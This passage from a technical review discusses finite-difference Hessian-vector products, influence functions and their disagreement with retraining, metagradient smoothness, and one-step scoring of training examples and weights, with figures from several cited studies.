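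The finite difference gives the average of H(θ + tv)v over all t between −h and h. Similarly, Granziol and Juarev prove that the second difference of the loss is a weighted average of the curvature over the same interval, with the most weight at the center. This average can differ greatly from the curvature at the center. For example, the function t²/2 + 0.001(1 − cos 100t) has a second derivative of 11 at t = 0, but its second difference with h = 0.1 is 1.37. The cosine term contributes most of the curvature at t = 0 but has little effect over the larger step. The averaged value may well be more useful for predicting the effect of a removal.

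### Step size at foundation-model scale

Granziol and Juarev bound the error of the finite-difference HVP by

(h²/6) ‖∇(Dᵥ³L)‖ + a rounding term proportional to ε‖∇L‖/h

where Dᵥ³L is the third derivative of the loss along v. This is the same tradeoff as for a central difference of outputs, so the best step again scales with the cube root of machine epsilon. They estimate a best step of 10⁻³ to 10⁻² in FP32, with errors of around 10⁻⁵, and a best step of about 0.1 in BF16, with errors of around 0.01.

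They then varied the step on Pythia-160M and used the HVPs to estimate the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure curvature along its main directions. A few large eigenvalues stood out for steps from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The working range is thus lower than the theory suggests. The FP32 estimate includes 10⁻², but it leaves out the ratio between the gradient and the higher derivatives.

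The number of weights also matters because v has length 1, so a step of h moves a typical weight by h/√P in a model with P weights. With 160 million weights and a step of 10⁻⁵, the shift is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. FP32 numbers near 0.02 are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so rounding erases the shift for many weights of that size. This could explain the failure at 10⁻⁵. In BF16, the spacing near 0.02 is 0.00012, and even a step of 10⁻³ would leave most such weights unchanged. Forming the shifted weights in FP32, as Sweeney does, avoids the BF16 problem.

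Granziol and Juarev also analyzed an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, using a step of 10⁻⁴. A typical weight then moves by only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A step that works on a small model can therefore be too small for a larger one, even in FP32.

They got almost identical spectra with BF16 and FP32, but they varied only the format for storing the direction vectors, so the comparison does not show that BF16 is adequate for the gradients or the shifted weights. They call their products exact but report no comparison with automatic differentiation. Their evidence is that the spectrum stays stable across step sizes, storage formats and amounts of data, which does not rule out bias.

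*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) compares exact Hessian-vector products (HVPs) with finite differences on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using them to predict how the order of training tasks affects the result. Replacing the exact products with forward differences at a step of 10⁻⁵ lowered prediction accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points, including a drop from 90% to 78% in one setting. The paper concludes that the method needs precise curvature. But it tested only one step size and only forward differences, which are generally less accurate than central differences, so a better finite difference might have closed much of the gap.

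### Interactions between layers

Granziol and Juarev also tested the common assumption that weights in different layers do not interact. They took a random direction covering the whole network and compared each layer's part of the full Hessian-vector product with the product obtained by perturbing only that layer's weights. On Qwen-0.6B, the relative error averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity 0.31. On a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, the error was 1.21 and the similarity was almost zero.

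These figures are a reason for caution about estimates in which many layers change together, but not about removals within a single layer, where the cross terms between layers are zero. Some of the disagreement may also be finite-difference noise, since there was no exact reference to compare against.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained network would change if one training example had a different weight in the loss. Suppose θ* minimizes the average loss over n examples. Add a small extra weight u to the loss ℓ(z) of one example z. The new minimum θ(u) satisfies

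∇L(θ(u)) + u∇ℓ(z) = 0

Differentiating with respect to u at u = 0 gives

θ′(0) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

Removing the example corresponds to u = −1/n, so the predicted change in the weights is H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)/n. The dot product of this change with the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the predicted change in that loss. As in attribution patching, the method calculates a slope and uses it to predict the effect of a finite change.

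The simplest case is a model that predicts the mean θ of n numbers, with a loss of ½(θ − y)² on each number y. Removing the value z changes the mean by (θ − z)/(n − 1), while the influence function predicts (θ − z)/n. The estimate is 10% too small for 10 examples and 0.1% for 1,000. When half of the data is removed, the estimate is 50% too small.

### Why influence estimates disagree with retraining

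In a neural network, the size of the step is only one source of error:

- **The finite step.** Removing one example out of millions is a tiny change in u, but the weights may still move far if the loss is nearly flat in some directions.
- **The inverse Hessian.** A flat direction has a curvature κ near zero, and the formula divides by κ. Researchers often add a damping constant λ to prevent this, which multiplies the response by κ/(κ + λ). With λ = 0.001, the response is halved at κ = 0.001 and falls by 91% at κ = 0.0001. Large networks also need an approximate method for the inverse itself.
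- **Incomplete convergence.** The derivation assumes that the gradient is zero at θ*. If training stopped early, further training would change the weights even with all the examples in place.
- **Random variation.** Two training runs on the same data can differ because of the starting weights, the order of the data or rounding. This affects the measurement rather than the estimate.

Random variation between retraining runs limits how strongly even perfect influence estimates can correlate with the measured effects. If this noise has twice the standard deviation of the true effects, the highest expected correlation is 0.45. Averaging 16 retraining runs per example would raise it to 0.89. A low correlation alone therefore does not show that the influence estimates are wrong.

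### Tests of influence functions

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. They started with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation was 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell in deeper networks, where the loss was more sharply curved.

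An approximate inverse Hessian did only slightly worse than the exact one on Iris, so the approximation was not the main problem on these networks. But the gap between the two grew with depth.

The table gives rank correlations for larger image classifiers trained with weight decay. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs. Basu and colleagues used the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence.

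| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The correlations fell as the networks got deeper, but the individual values are imprecise because, with 40 examples, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.16. The correlations also depended on the test image. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was only 0.09 for an image with a median loss. Weight decay did not consistently raise the correlation. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18's correlation was 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it.

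On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. Basu and colleagues doubt that retraining can provide a reliable reference at this scale. When they trained the original network for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The retraining runs that left out an image also lasted two epochs, so the extra training could easily hide the effect of removing that image. A fairer reference would be an equally long run on the full data with the same random seed. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images, which produces a larger effect but also makes the step larger.

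Researchers still disagreed about what caused the fragility. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) first checked influence functions in cases where the convexity assumption holds, then examined the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate them.

### What a damped influence function estimates

Besides being a numerical fix, damping can represent a penalty for moving away from the original solution θ*. If training without the example starts from θ* and includes the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖², the same derivation gives the damped response, −(H + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z). The damped influence function therefore describes a new solution that stays close to the original, whereas full retraining may reach a very different one.

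Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that influence functions often match the results of retraining poorly but closely match those of a modified training problem that penalizes changes to both the weights and the network's predictions. As with activation patches, part of the apparent error comes from comparing an estimate with the wrong target.

Later work used approximate curvature to compute influence functions for much larger models, with tens of billions of parameters, as Granziol and Juarev describe. Their own HVPs could be used to solve for the inverse Hessian without assuming that layers are independent. But their published experiments cover spectra and interactions between layers, so they do not show whether this would improve agreement with retraining. Other recent methods avoid the inverse Hessian by differentiating through the whole training run or by considering a single training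 step.

### Metasmoothness

A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a setting of its training, such as the weight of each example. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, compute it by applying the chain rule to every training step. This method doesn't assume convergence or need an inverse Hessian. To save memory, their algorithm stores only some intermediate states and reruns parts of the training to recover the others, so training must be deterministic. For 1,000 steps, one configuration stores on the order of 30 states and needs computation equivalent to four training runs.

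Even an exact metagradient can be useless. Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful with standard training procedures. Small changes to the training setup can change the result erratically, so the slope at one point is a poor predictor of the effect of a larger change.

They use finite differences to detect this. Let f(t) be the output after training with the setup shifted by t in some direction. From three training runs, they compute

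|f(2h) − 2f(h) + f(0)| / h²

which measures how much the slope changes over one step. They call this quantity metasmoothness, though a lower value means a smoother response.

Because its scale is hard to interpret, they also define an empirical score from −1 to 1, for which higher is smoother:

1. Train with shifts of 0, h and 2h, and record the final weights.
2. For each weight, check whether it moved in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. Agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1.
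3. Average these values, weighting each by the distance between the weight's values in the first and third runs.

Suppose one weight goes from 0 to 1 to 3, and another from 0 to 2 to 1. The first agrees and has a weighting of 3, while the second disagrees and has a weighting of 1, so the score is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. If the runs differ only by independent noise, the score is close to 0 for a large network.

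A high score does not guarantee an accurate extrapolation. The weight that went from 0 to 1 to 3 counts as full agreement, although its rate of change doubled. The test also covers only one direction at one starting point.

Engstrom and colleagues tested ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 by perturbing the pixels of 1,000 training images. Wider networks, smaller final outputs and normalization before the activation functions all made training smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. The smoothness score strongly predicted how well metagradients could change the validation loss.

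They then used metagradients with smoother training procedures in several applications. By altering a small fraction of the training images, they lowered a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it only to 91%. They also used metagradients to select fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B. The model scored 42.5% on the knowledge test MMLU when fine-tuned on the selected data, compared with 41.2% when fine-tuned on all the data. The selection algorithm uses only the sign of each metagradient, so the second result is evidence for the estimated directions of the effects rather than their sizes.

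### Scoring weights and data from one training step

In *One Algorithm, Two Goals*, Chen, Yang and Wu (2026) study which weights to update and which examples to use when fine-tuning a language model. They predict the effect of a single gradient step, which avoids differentiating through a long training run.

For each example n and weight d, they multiply the example's gradient for that weight by the gradient of the validation loss and by the step size η. This gives the predicted reduction in validation loss:

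| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Example's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Example B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weight's score | 4 | 0 | |

Each example's score is its row total, and each weight's score is its column total. The scores depend on each other. For example, keeping only example B raises the score of weight 2 from 0 to 2. On Llama-3.2-3B, ignoring this dependence lost 5.2% of the predicted benefit when selecting examples and 3.6% when selecting weights.

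Chen and colleagues bound the error of the one-step prediction. If g is the total gradient behind the step, the error is at most

(β/2) η²‖g‖² for the first-order estimate and (ρ/6) η³‖g‖³ for the second-order one.

The first bound assumes that the gradient of the validation loss changes by at most β times the distance moved. The second assumes that the loss's Hessian changes by at most ρ times that distance, as in the bound for patches. ReLU kinks can violate both assumptions.

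The second-order bound requires the full Hessian, which is impractical here. Chen and colleagues replace it with a diagonal matrix based on the typical size of recent gradients. The resulting error is proportional to η², as is the second-order correction, so a poor approximation can cancel the correction's advantage. The replacement is also always positive, so it cannot represent negative curvature.

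The table gives average rank correlations between the predicted rankings and the results of 50, 200 and 500 steps of actual training. The short initial training used 5% of the data.

| Starting point and estimate | Examples | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, first-order | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Original model, with curvature | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| After initial training, first-order | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| After initial training, with curvature | 0.82 | 0.79 |

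The improvement from curvature is hard to reconcile with the formula. Substituting the paper's step size makes the correction to the validation gradient equal to half the learning rate times the curvature value times the average training gradient. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a curvature value of at most 1, the correction is at most 0.000005 times the average training gradient. Such a small correction should rarely change a ranking unless the validation gradient is also tiny, so the code may scale the curvature differently.

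The agreement also declined over longer training. The bounds cover one plain gradient step, but the runs use AdamW, which rescales each weight's update, and every step moves the model further from its starting point.
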